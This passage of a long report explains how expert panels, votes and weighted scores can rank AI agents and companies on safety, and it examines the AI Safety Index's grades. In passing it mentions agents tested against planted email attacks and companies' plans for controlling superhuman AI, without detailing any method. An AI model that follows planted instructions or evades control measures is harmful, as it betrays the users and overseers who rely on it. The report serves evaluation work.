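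None of these numbers suits a choice between two or three products. Ten comparisons per item would give the ministry 30 for A, B and C, or ten per pair, and a 6–4 result is almost no evidence that one system is better. The guidelines are for ranking many essays of very different quality, while agents on a shortlist may differ little. If 60% of the votes favour A, the ministry needs about 100 independent votes for the 95% range to exclude an even split. For five or fewer items, Jones and Davies suggest that asking each expert to rank them all may work better than comparing pairs.

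The statistics can be simple. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores were less reliable or valid than modelled ones in only about a fifth of cases. If experts compare every pair of agents equally often, the ministry can just report the share of comparisons each agent won.

Some software uses adaptive pairing, which tries to reduce the number of votes needed by choosing each new pair based on earlier results, usually matching items with similar scores. Close comparisons do give more information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison where the favourite has a 53% chance of winning gives about three times as much information as one where it has a 91% chance. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a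 reliability above 0.8 from random data. Items that win their first comparisons by luck are then paired with each other, and rarely with the early losers. Few later votes can correct the gap between the two groups, so the scores look well separated.

The problem also appears with real work. For English essays by 16-year-olds, adaptive pairing gave an apparent reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction. Non-adaptive pairing gave 0.72, yet its scores matched outside measures of the pupils' ability slightly better. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that one provider, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns, and that the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Jones and Davies advise pairing at random. The ministry has only three agents to compare, so its experts can judge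 every pair and it would gain nothing from adaptive pairing.

### Expert votes on AI answers

In 2025, OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement test whether GPT-5 in thinking mode would help someone plan a violent attack. They wrote their own requests and saw answers from GPT-5 and the older model o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%.

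That interval is as narrow as one from about 4,450 independent votes. But only 25 people voted, and each person's votes probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is likely to be greater. OpenAI doesn't report how much the 25 voters agreed. It calls the effect large, citing an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.61, but that compares 65.1% with 34.9%. Comparing 65.1% with an even split gives 0.31. The vote also doesn't measure how often either model gave an attacker useful help, which is what a regulator would want to know.

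Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, do report agreement. Clinicians compared a model trained for therapy with the model it was built from, again without knowing which was which, and could declare a tie. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, though by smaller margins on safety and overall preference. Kappa was only 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, but these values understate agreement because kappa tends to be low when one side wins most of the votes. With ties excluded, a clinician's choice matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time on safety and 65.5% on overall preference. The clinicians thus seem to have agreed more when asked specifically about safety than when asked which answer was better, but they often disagreed about whether the answers differed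 at all.

In the largest of these comparisons, the model clinicians preferred most did worse on harmlessness than the next two. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians on answers by 13 models, most of them now old. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS came first in the votes, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2% for second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for third-placed DeepSeek-Chat. The models' Bradley–Terry scores imply that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to DeepSeek-Chat about 60% of the time.

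These rates don't prove that GPT-OSS is the more dangerous model, because the models received different sets of questions. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The rank correlation between preference scores and harmlessness failures, calculated from the 12 models in its main table, is −0.06, which is practically none, but a chart in the paper shows −0.64. The paper also reports failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones, both higher than the rate for any single model in the table.

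Comparing clinicians' votes with their own ratings is more informative, because both concern the same two answers. In 5,162 comparisons, the winning answer had a better harmlessness rating than the loser 54% of the time, an equal rating 42% of the time and a worse one 4% of the time. When the ratings differed, clinicians therefore chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. Their votes in the tied cases must have depended on something other than rated harmlessness.

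Presentation accounted for part of that. Winning answers tended to be longer, and length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, but completeness can also affect safety, since an answer that omits "go to hospital now" is dangerous. The two groups of features overlap heavily, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of style on the votes from the effect of safety.

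A ranking based on votes can be misleading even when every vote is sensible, because all votes count equally. A model that gives the slightly better answer 80 times in 100 and a dangerous one the other 20 times wins by 80 to 20. Elhassan and colleagues try to correct for safety by reversing any vote that contradicts the clinician's own harmlessness or accuracy rating, then refitting the statistical model that produces the ranking. This changes the order of the AI models, but a reversed vote still counts the same whether the losing answer was a little misleading or could have killed someone. The ranking should therefore be reported alongside each model's failure rate.

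### Why crowd votes are no substitute

Public chat leaderboards use the same mathematics. Visitors type a request, see two anonymous replies and vote for the one they prefer. The site collects far more votes than any panel could, which makes its estimate of visitors' preferences more precise, but those preferences don't measure safety.

Visitors usually can't see the relevant faults. Someone who asks for a drug's dose because she doesn't know it won't notice when a fluent reply gets it wrong. Visitors' requests are also a poor sample. Beikzadeh and colleagues point out that widely used collections of preference votes, including one from the Arena leaderboard, mostly concern things like programming and storytelling. Some voters also want the harmful answer. A person who asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email will probably vote for the model that gives it, so a correct refusal counts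 as a loss.

Even well-meaning users may value other qualities above safety. Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems, and 62.7% rated empathy as their top priority in a therapy chatbot. A model trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but only 47.8% on safety. Language models playing patients judged these comparisons, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but they show how a model could top a popularity ranking without being safer than its rivals.

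Crowd votes suit questions that ordinary users are best able to answer. The ministry's staff can judge which agent's warnings are easier to understand or which agent interrupts them too often, but not whether a harmless-looking email contains hidden instructions.

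## Scoring systems on several criteria and weighing them

The votes on agents A, B and C formed a circle because the security testers, auditors and office managers each cared most about a different failing. More votes would not have settled which failing matters most. In multi-criteria decision analysis, the panel rates the systems on several criteria and decides directly how much each one matters.

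The British government's guide for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), allows the method only for cutting a long list of options down to a short one. For the final choice, departments have to compare costs with benefits or effects. The ministry could similarly score a dozen agents on several criteria, then estimate the expected damage for the two or three left on the short list.

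### Criteria and scales

A criterion is worth including if the systems differ on it and the difference matters to someone. Suppose the ministry chooses two criteria. Misuse resistance is the percentage of planted attacks that an agent resists, and agent behaviour is the percentage of ordinary email tasks that it finishes honestly and within its instructions. The scores below are invented and unrelated to the earlier figures for A and B.

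| | Misuse resistance | Agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 40 |
| Agent B | 55 | 70 |

With equal weights, B wins by 62.5 to 60. Suppose someone splits misuse resistance into two criteria, resistance to attacks hidden in emails and resistance to attacks hidden in attachments. If each agent keeps its original misuse score on both, and all three criteria get equal weight, misuse has two thirds of the weight and A wins by 66.7 to 60. This double counting is easy to miss on a long list. The British guide recommends looking for criteria where performance on one directly causes performance on another. Correlated scores alone don't prove double counting, because a careful developer may do well on two unrelated criteria.

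Each scale also needs fixed end points. Here 0 means that the agent resists no attacks, or finishes no tasks properly, and 100 means that it resists every attack, or finishes every task properly. The British guide instead gives the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100. This is quick, but a score of 100 only means that an option is the best of its group, and adding a new option can change all the scores.

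Using the percentages directly as scores assumes that every extra point is worth the same, and the ministry may disagree. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of successful attacks, while one from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. For work that needs high rigour, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* recommends value functions, which are curves that convert a measurement into a score according to how much each improvement matters.

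### Adding up and varying the weights

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

*V* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are a system's scores on the *n* criteria and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, which add up to 1. If *w* is the weight of misuse resistance, A's total is 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) and B's is 55*w* + 70(1 − *w*). The totals are equal when *w* is 30/55, so A wins only if misuse resistance has more than about 0.545 of the weight.

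To find the weights, the organisers ask the experts to imagine an agent with the worst score, 0, on both scales, and to choose which score they would raise to 100 if they could raise only one. That improvement, called a swing, gets 100 points, and the experts then score the other swing relative to it. If they choose misuse resistance and give agent behaviour 80 points, the weights are 100/180 and 80/180, and A wins by 62.2 to 61.7. If they give agent behaviour 90 points, B wins by 62.1 to 61.1. The result changes at about 83 points, and few experts could say with confidence whether they mean 80 or 85.

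Organisers should therefore report the weight at which the winner changes, and vary the scores as well. In an example in the British guide, a small change in the weights moves option C from second place to first, by 83 to 82.5. However, C's score on the first criterion is 40 in the guide's scoring table and 80 in its later tables, with no explanation. With a score of 40, C gets only 75 under the new weights and option A stays first. The reversal depends on what looks like a copying error, which varying the weights alone would not have revealed.

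### Why importance is not a weight

Many scoring exercises skip the question about swings and ask only how important each criterion is. The answer has no meaning without a range, meaning how much the options differ on that criterion. The British guide gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have very little weight in the choice.

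The same mistake can reverse the ministry's choice. Suppose the experts consider misuse resistance and agent behaviour equally important, so B wins by 62.5 to 60. An analyst notices that every agent on the market resists between 50% and 90% of attacks, and rescales the misuse scores so that 50% scores 0 and 90% scores 100. A's misuse score becomes 75 and B's becomes 12.5. With equal weights, A now wins by 57.5 to 41.3, although neither agent has changed and the experts still consider the two criteria equally important.

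Asking experts about swings prevents this. The redrawn scale covers 40 percentage points instead of 100, so an expert who values every percentage point equally would value its swing at 40% of what it was before. The weights become 0.286 for misuse resistance and 0.714 for agent behaviour, and B again scores higher, by 53.6 to 50. When the weights are not fixed, as in the AI Safety Index, each reviewer may weigh the criteria differently without saying so.

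### When one criterion depends on another

A weighted sum is valid only if the experts' preferences on some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. Safety criteria often don't meet this condition. Suppose a panel rates two models on their ability to help make malware and on how easily users can get past their safeguards, with 100 as the most dangerous score on both. Model X gets 100 and 0, and model Y gets 50 and 50. With equal weights, both total 50. But if nobody can get past X's safeguards, attackers can't use its ability, while Y will help some of them.

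*Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) makes the same objection to scoring drugs this way, which is that a sum doesn't capture how harmfulness and addictiveness combine. People can't stop taking water, but it does no damage, and arsenic is deadly, but nobody wants it. The serious problem is a substance that is both harmful and addictive.

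Organisers can detect this while scoring, because an expert asked about one criterion will answer "it depends" and name another. The simplest remedy is to combine the two criteria into one before scoring. Instead of rating knowledge and safeguards separately, the panel could estimate the probability that an attacker gets useful help, which already accounts for both. More complicated formulas exist, but they are harder for experts to answer questions about and for a minister to check.

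### Requirements that nothing can offset

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable when the criteria are clear logs and fast repairs, but much less so when a low score means that a model gives out instructions for a nerve agent.

A high average can hide a very low score on one criterion. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, a study from a company that sells safety tests, Contreras (2025) reports that the models' average scores across ten kinds of risk ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. As a group, the models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A model that scored 95% on nine kinds of risk and 24% on the tenth would average 87.9%, higher than any of the 20.

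*A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) combines its results into one number, the Relative Danger Coefficient. The researchers gave models 170 prompts in 22 categories, checked the answers automatically, and applied different weights to uncertain, partly risky and directly harmful ones. Weighting answers this way is better than counting refusals, but with such a formula, enough partly risky answers still count as much as one that could get somebody killed.

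The alternative is to set minimum requirements and apply them before adding up the scores. If the ministry requires at least 50 on both criteria, A's 40 for agent behaviour rules it out, whatever the weights. British departments do this with a traffic-light rating, in which a single red removes an option.

A minimum has its own faults. An agent that scores 49 fails and one that scores 51 passes, although a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points at that level. The ministry could instead require the panel to be 90% sure that an agent meets the minimum, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It should also set the requirement before anyone sees the scores, because afterwards it could exclude any agent it wanted to by changing the minimum a few points. If no agent passes, the ministry should keep its present arrangement for now. A weighted sum can't rule out every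 agent, because one always ranks first.

### The analytic hierarchy process and outranking

The analytic hierarchy process, which the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, replaces scores with pairwise comparisons. Experts say how many times better one system is than another on each criterion, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, and compare the importance of the criteria in the same way. The questions are easy to answer, and the method includes a check for contradictions. If an expert says that A is three times as good as B and B is twice as good as C, she should also say that A is six times as good as C. *Seclens* (2026), a framework for comparing language models at finding security flaws in software, lists the process among the widely used methods for choosing technology.

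In its original form, the method converts the comparisons into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion. This can cause rank reversal, where adding another system changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose injection resistance and log quality have equal weight. A is four times as good as B on injection resistance, and B is five times as good as A on log quality. A's shares are 4/5 and 1/6, which average 48.3%, so B wins with 51.7%. Then the ministry adds agent C, which is B sold under another name. A now comes first with 37.9%, against 31.1% each for B and C, because the two identical agents split their combined share on each criterion.

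Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example of this kind in 1983. Saaty replied that a copy can legitimately make an option less attractive, as when someone no longer wants a hat after seeing it on everybody else. This reasoning doesn't apply to safety, because an agent doesn't become more dangerous when another company sells the same one. Dividing each score by the best system's score, instead of by the total, removes the effect for copies. It doesn't fix another common mistake, which is to ask how many times more important one criterion is than another without giving a range.

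Outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, compare systems in pairs instead of adding up their scores. One system outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria with enough of the total weight, and not far worse on any of the rest. Suppose misuse resistance has a weight of 0.6, the ministry requires 0.55, and a deficit of more than 25 points on any criterion counts as a veto. A has enough weight to outrank B, but it is 30 points behind on agent behaviour, so the veto applies. B can't outrank A either, because it has only 0.4 of the weight.

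The veto limits compensation without setting a fixed minimum. However, the method may leave the ministry without a winner, as here, and the result depends on cut-offs that are as hard to justify as weights. Raising the veto to 35 points would give A the contract. Outranking is most useful for showing that two systems are too different for a total score to decide between them.

### Merging rankings

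A panel can avoid scores and weights by having each expert rank the systems, but it must still choose a rule for merging the rankings, and that choice can change which system wins, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) also illustrates. Suppose four experts rank three systems A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. If the system with the most first places wins, the winner is A. If the organisers first drop B, which has the fewest first places, its two supporters move to C, and C beats A by five to four. If the systems are compared in pairs, B wins, beating A by five to four and C by six to three.

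In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all such trouble. If there are at least three systems and at least two rankings, no rule that turns every possible combination of rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If every ranking puts A above B, the merged ranking does too.
- The merged order of A and B depends only on how each ranking orders A and B, and not on where it puts C.
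- No single ranking always decides the result.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for these problems in HELM MMLU, a set of results for language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. It treats each measurement, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter that ranks the models. For the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The models are old, but they form the same kind of circle as the ministry's three agents.

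Averaging the ranks avoids circles but breaks the second condition. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but fairly fast, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. A company could exploit this by entering a weak model to lower a rival's rank.

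Gordienko and colleagues found circular rankings in 51 subjects, but they were searching for them, so this figure doesn't show how common they are. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measurements and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Even 93.65% is too high, because four of the six measurements were slightly different ways of marking the same answers. When all three measurements in a vote were versions of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent, but only because accuracy alone decided it. With one measurement of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ranking was consistent 80.84% of the time. Safety criteria usually differ as much as accuracy and speed do, so 80.84% is probably the better guide for a panel.

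Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real ones may be more orderly. For example, the experts might agree on how to line up the agents from most cautious to most permissive. If each expert has a favourite point on that line and likes agents less the further they are from it, majority voting among an odd number of experts can't produce a circle. Where no such pattern exists, Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether majority voting gives a consistent ranking anyway. If it doesn't, they suggest looking for an agent that beats all the others and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every agent outside it. In the ministry's example, that group would contain all three agents, which accurately reflects the experts' rankings but doesn't narrow the choice.

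The theorem doesn't apply to weighted scores, because they record how much better one system is than another as well as which is better. If the scales have fixed end points, adding system C to the comparison doesn't change system A's total. But this advantage depends on the weights, which have to make a point for misuse resistance comparable with a point for agent behaviour. If the experts can't set such weights, their totals will look more informative than rankings without being so.

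### The drug-harms panel

The best-known expert panel of this kind compared drugs. The British government dismissed its drugs adviser, the psychiatrist David Nutt, in 2009 after he publicly questioned its policy. He then founded an independent committee whose members, with two invited specialists, scored 20 drugs in a one-day workshop. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports the results. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* notes that an earlier version of Nutt's scale, unlike the 2010 version, did not weight its criteria.

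The panel used 16 criteria, nine for harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven for harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and 0 meant no harm. After swing weighting, harm to users had 46% of the weight and harm to others 54%. Alcohol had the highest overall score at 72, followed by heroin at 55 and crack at 54. Powder cocaine scored 27, tobacco 26 and the sedative GHB 19.

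Caulkins and colleagues object that these totals mix two units. By their account, the panel judged harm to users per person but harm to others mainly for the whole country. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users, yet tobacco's total is only about a third higher than GHB's. The two drugs got the same score for harm to users, so smoking's greater popularity affected only the scores for harm to others. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it rated harm per conversation on one criterion and harm per year on another.

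Caulkins and colleagues also argue that a government could not decide what to ban from a ranking alone, even a perfect one. Much of a drug's harm, such as police costs and gang violence, depends on policy rather than on the chemical itself. In their words, "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies." A ban on alcohol would remove some harms and create others, so alcohol's first place in the ranking is not an argument for banning it. They would replace the ranking with a table that has a row for each drug under each policy and a column for each kind of harm. The ministry can do the same by giving agent A one row with its outgoing filter on and another with it off.

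*Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that Nutt defended the earlier scale from 2007 as imperfect but "good enough to be useful". He argued that politicians are used to a single scale because governments already put each drug into a single legal class. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to keep classifying drugs by instinct, but it doesn't address the objection about units. The panel could have fixed that problem and still produced a single score. Caulkins and colleagues responded that if the public struggles with several dimensions, experts should help people understand them instead of removing them.

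Later panels repeated the exercise in other countries. *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman et al., 2025) describes one at Ohio State University, where 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria. Lawrence Phillips, one of Nutt's two co-authors, ran the meeting. Some participants wanted to treat the harm to each user and the number of users as separate criteria. Phillips told them that earlier panels had counted both together as harm to users, which contradicts the critics' account of the 2010 study. This disagreement about what half the scores measured shows that the study's definitions weren't clear enough.

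Fentanyl came first in the American ranking with 90, followed by methamphetamine, crack and heroin, with alcohol fifth at 73. Alcohol's total was almost the same as in the British ranking, where it came four places higher. Totals from two panels aren't in the same unit, because 100 stands for the worst drug on the list on each criterion and each panel sets its own weights.

For the drugs that both panels scored, the correlation between the American and British totals was 0.87, which Broman et al. take as evidence that the findings are valid. It shows that the method gives similar results with different experts. But the two panels shared a facilitator and most of their criteria, and any two panels that put heroin near the top and magic mushrooms at the bottom will get a high correlation. If every panel made the same mistake, such as confusion about the number of users, repeating the exercise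 could fail to reveal it.

The American ranking was fairly robust to changes in the weights. The risk of death from a single use had 8.1% of the weight, which could rise to 15% before the order of the top four changed. Fentanyl stayed first even with that weight at zero. Phillips told the panel that errors of up to five points in a score don't affect the overall results. This is plausible with 18 criteria, where such an error on one criterion moves a total by at most 0.4 points. It would be bad advice for the ministry, because a five-point error on agent behaviour would move the total by 2.2 points, which is more than A's lead of 0.6.

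### Whose weights to use

Both sides of the drugs debate accept that weights are value judgements. Broman et al. write that "data cannot provide weights" and suggest asking the public, since police officers, politicians and people who use drugs may weigh the harms differently. Caulkins et al. add that scientists' values may differ from voters'. Experts on AI are no better qualified to decide how much a stolen file matters compared with a hundred unfinished tasks.

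*Seclens* gives different roles different weights. It measures language models on 35 dimensions. Each of five roles has its own selection of these, with 80 points of weight divided among them. The selection for the chief information security officer, for example, has 16 dimensions. The framework concerns how useful a model is for finding flaws, but the same arrangement would work for safety. People can then argue about the weights without disputing the measurements again. The weights should still change when the list of models does, because a dimension on which all the models perform equally well can't help anyone choose between them.

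In the ministry, the security office might give misuse resistance 0.7 of the weight, while the office managers might give it 0.4. The security office's weights favour A by 68 to 59.5, and the managers' weights favour B by 64 to 56. Averaging the two results gives A a lead of a quarter of a point, which reflects neither group's view. The report should give the minister both results and the weight at which the winner changes. She can then decide whether going from resisting no attacks to resisting all of them is worth at least 1.2 times as much as the same improvement in agent behaviour. If it is, she should buy A, provided A meets the minimum requirements.

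## How panels have graded AI companies and biological tools

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has produced the AI Safety Index since November 2024. A panel of seven experts grades companies, not products, on how responsibly they develop and release AI. The reviewers choose their own weights and don't publish them, so readers can't see or change them as the minister can with the weights behind the ministry's totals. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the newest on the institute's website on 2 December.

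### From 37 indicators to one score

The institute's staff first chose nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. They considered which developers had highly ranked models on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026 and which were still investing in new ones, and they required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Hundreds of smaller developers were never candidates, so the company ranked last in the index isn't necessarily the least safe in the world.

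The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which they group into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside checks on those tests |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and handling severe risks |
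| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary agreements, positions on new laws |

Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Staff put the evidence into grading sheets, with a column for each company under each indicator. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies tend to follow laws and draft standards where American ones publish voluntary commitments. A reviewer who knew only the American system might mistake that difference for a lack of interest in safety.

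Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. The sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so all nine companies could get an A or all nine could fail. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a grade for current harms mainly on the four benchmarks while another bases it on a single scandal. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

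Equal averaging still gives some indicators more weight than others. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain alike, each of the four on existential safety carries 4.2% of the total, while each of the ten on information sharing carries 1.7%. The difference comes from the number of indicators the institute put in each domain, not from a judgement that a company's existential safety plan matters two and a half times as much as its published instructions to models.

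The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This lets reviewers be frank about companies that may fund their field, but readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or were split. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without reviewers' names, would show how far apart they were.

### The grades and what they leave out

These are the scores and domain grades from July 2026:

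| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
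| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Converting the domain grades back into numbers and averaging them gives every company a lower overall score than the published one. Anthropic gets 2.55 instead of 2.66, and Mistral gets 0.12 instead of 0.33.

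The Future of Life Institute probably rounds down when it turns scores into letter grades. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's summary because a C+ starts at 2.3, although the same score also appears as a C+ in one place in the full report. Likewise, xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. If the domain grades follow the same rule, an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and Mistral's five Fs average about 0.2. At least one reviewer must then have graded Mistral above an F in at least one of those domains.

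Rounding down also exaggerates some changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but another 0.02 points would have kept it at a C+.

### Which places depend on the weights

Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as every other company's in all six domains. The institute reports that OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on risk assessment, although both received a C+. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4 points. Even with the largest lead the letter grades allow, OpenAI would come first overall only if risk assessment had at least about 57% of the weight and the other five domains shared the rest equally.

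The top four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, would also keep their places if the index left out any one of the six domains, even allowing for the rounding.

Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful. The two companies have the same letter grade in every domain except governance, where Alibaba Cloud's is higher, so ranking them by letter grade would put Alibaba Cloud ahead. In a domain graded by five reviewers, a company's overall score would have risen by 0.01 if one reviewer had raised its grade by a single step, such as from D to D+.

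Alibaba Cloud ranks above xAI because of its better grade for current harms. Reviewers noted that Alibaba Cloud did better than they expected on benchmarks, but they gave xAI a failing grade in this domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. xAI has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, and going by the letter grades, it would move ahead if those two domains each counted about 2.4 times as much as the others. Because the letters are rounded from decimal scores, the actual figure could be as low as 1.8, or much higher. Someone who mostly cares about harm that has already happened would keep Alibaba Cloud ahead, while someone worried about much more capable future models might reasonably prefer xAI because it has a published framework.

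Comparisons between editions are less reliable than comparisons within one. Between December and July, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. In that time, the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and put both in the domain where xAI now has an F. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and one new reviewer joined the panel. Part of the fall may therefore come from changes to the index rather than to the company. Nobody can check this by removing the new indicators, because the reviewers gave one grade for the whole domain.

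### The reasons behind the grades

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for working out what a company should change. On risk assessment, they found almost no independent review of the companies' own tests, and they found that no company had run an uplift study for the model under review. The grading sheet for Google DeepMind lists early results from an outside laboratory trial, but that trial seems to have involved an earlier model.

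Some apparent strengths came with reservations. External organisations tested OpenAI's models more broadly than most other companies' models, but OpenAI disclosed that the tests finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. If the model had been dangerous to use internally, the tests would have come too late.

Five companies had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Reviewers complained that the danger thresholds are rarely numerical and that it is often unclear who could stop a release. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Under several of the new versions, a company's actions depend partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic's B- for its framework therefore reflects both credit for the document's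 detail and doubts about whether the company will follow it.

The grades for existential safety rest on even less direct evidence, because nobody has yet had to control an AI system that exceeds human abilities in every area. Reviewers credited the three leading companies mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer rejected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention." Many researchers would reply that developers can't prevent a fault they can't detect. A panel with more interpretability researchers might have given Anthropic a higher grade for the same work.

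On governance, reviewers compared written policies with what happened to employees who spoke up. They gave Meta credit for its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. This is a sensible way to grade a policy, but it works only where someone has tested the policy in public.

### Whether disclosure counts as safety

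A company that takes precautions but doesn't describe them may get an F, because the reviewers have nothing to grade. The institute accepts that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. It used the survey to let companies fill gaps in the public evidence. But it chose indicators for which such evidence exists, so the index omits some important practices, such as protecting model weights from theft.

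Judging by the letter grades, removing the information-sharing domain would only make Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are nearly tied, swap places. But this removes only part of the reward for disclosure, because reviewers also need published material to grade the other domains. Under risk assessment, for example, the grading sheet contains no information from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral about tests of whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons.

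Reviewers also disagreed about how to grade missing evidence. On whistleblowing, some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. Depending on the reviewer, a lack of evidence could count as a failing or slightly in a company's favour. A panel should settle this before grading starts, for instance by telling reviewers to leave a grade blank when they have no evidence and reporting how many did so.

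Disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage. Only OpenAI explained how the timing of its external tests related to internal use, and the institute advised only OpenAI to test before broad internal use. Its rivals may do the same or worse. If companies are regularly criticised for what they disclose and can avoid this by staying silent, they have less reason to answer the next survey.

Another remedy is to rely more on measurements that don't need the company's cooperation. The index already does this with the benchmarks under current harms, but one reviewer called them "not a fully representative assessment of current harm." They barely cover suicides after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, or people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. The institute added the indicator on serious incidents partly for this reason, but counting incidents puts companies with many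 users at a disadvantage.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework isn't suited to its approach, according to NDTV. It releases the weights of its models, so customers can modify them and run them on their own computers. The company argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that this lets each customer add the controls it needs, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

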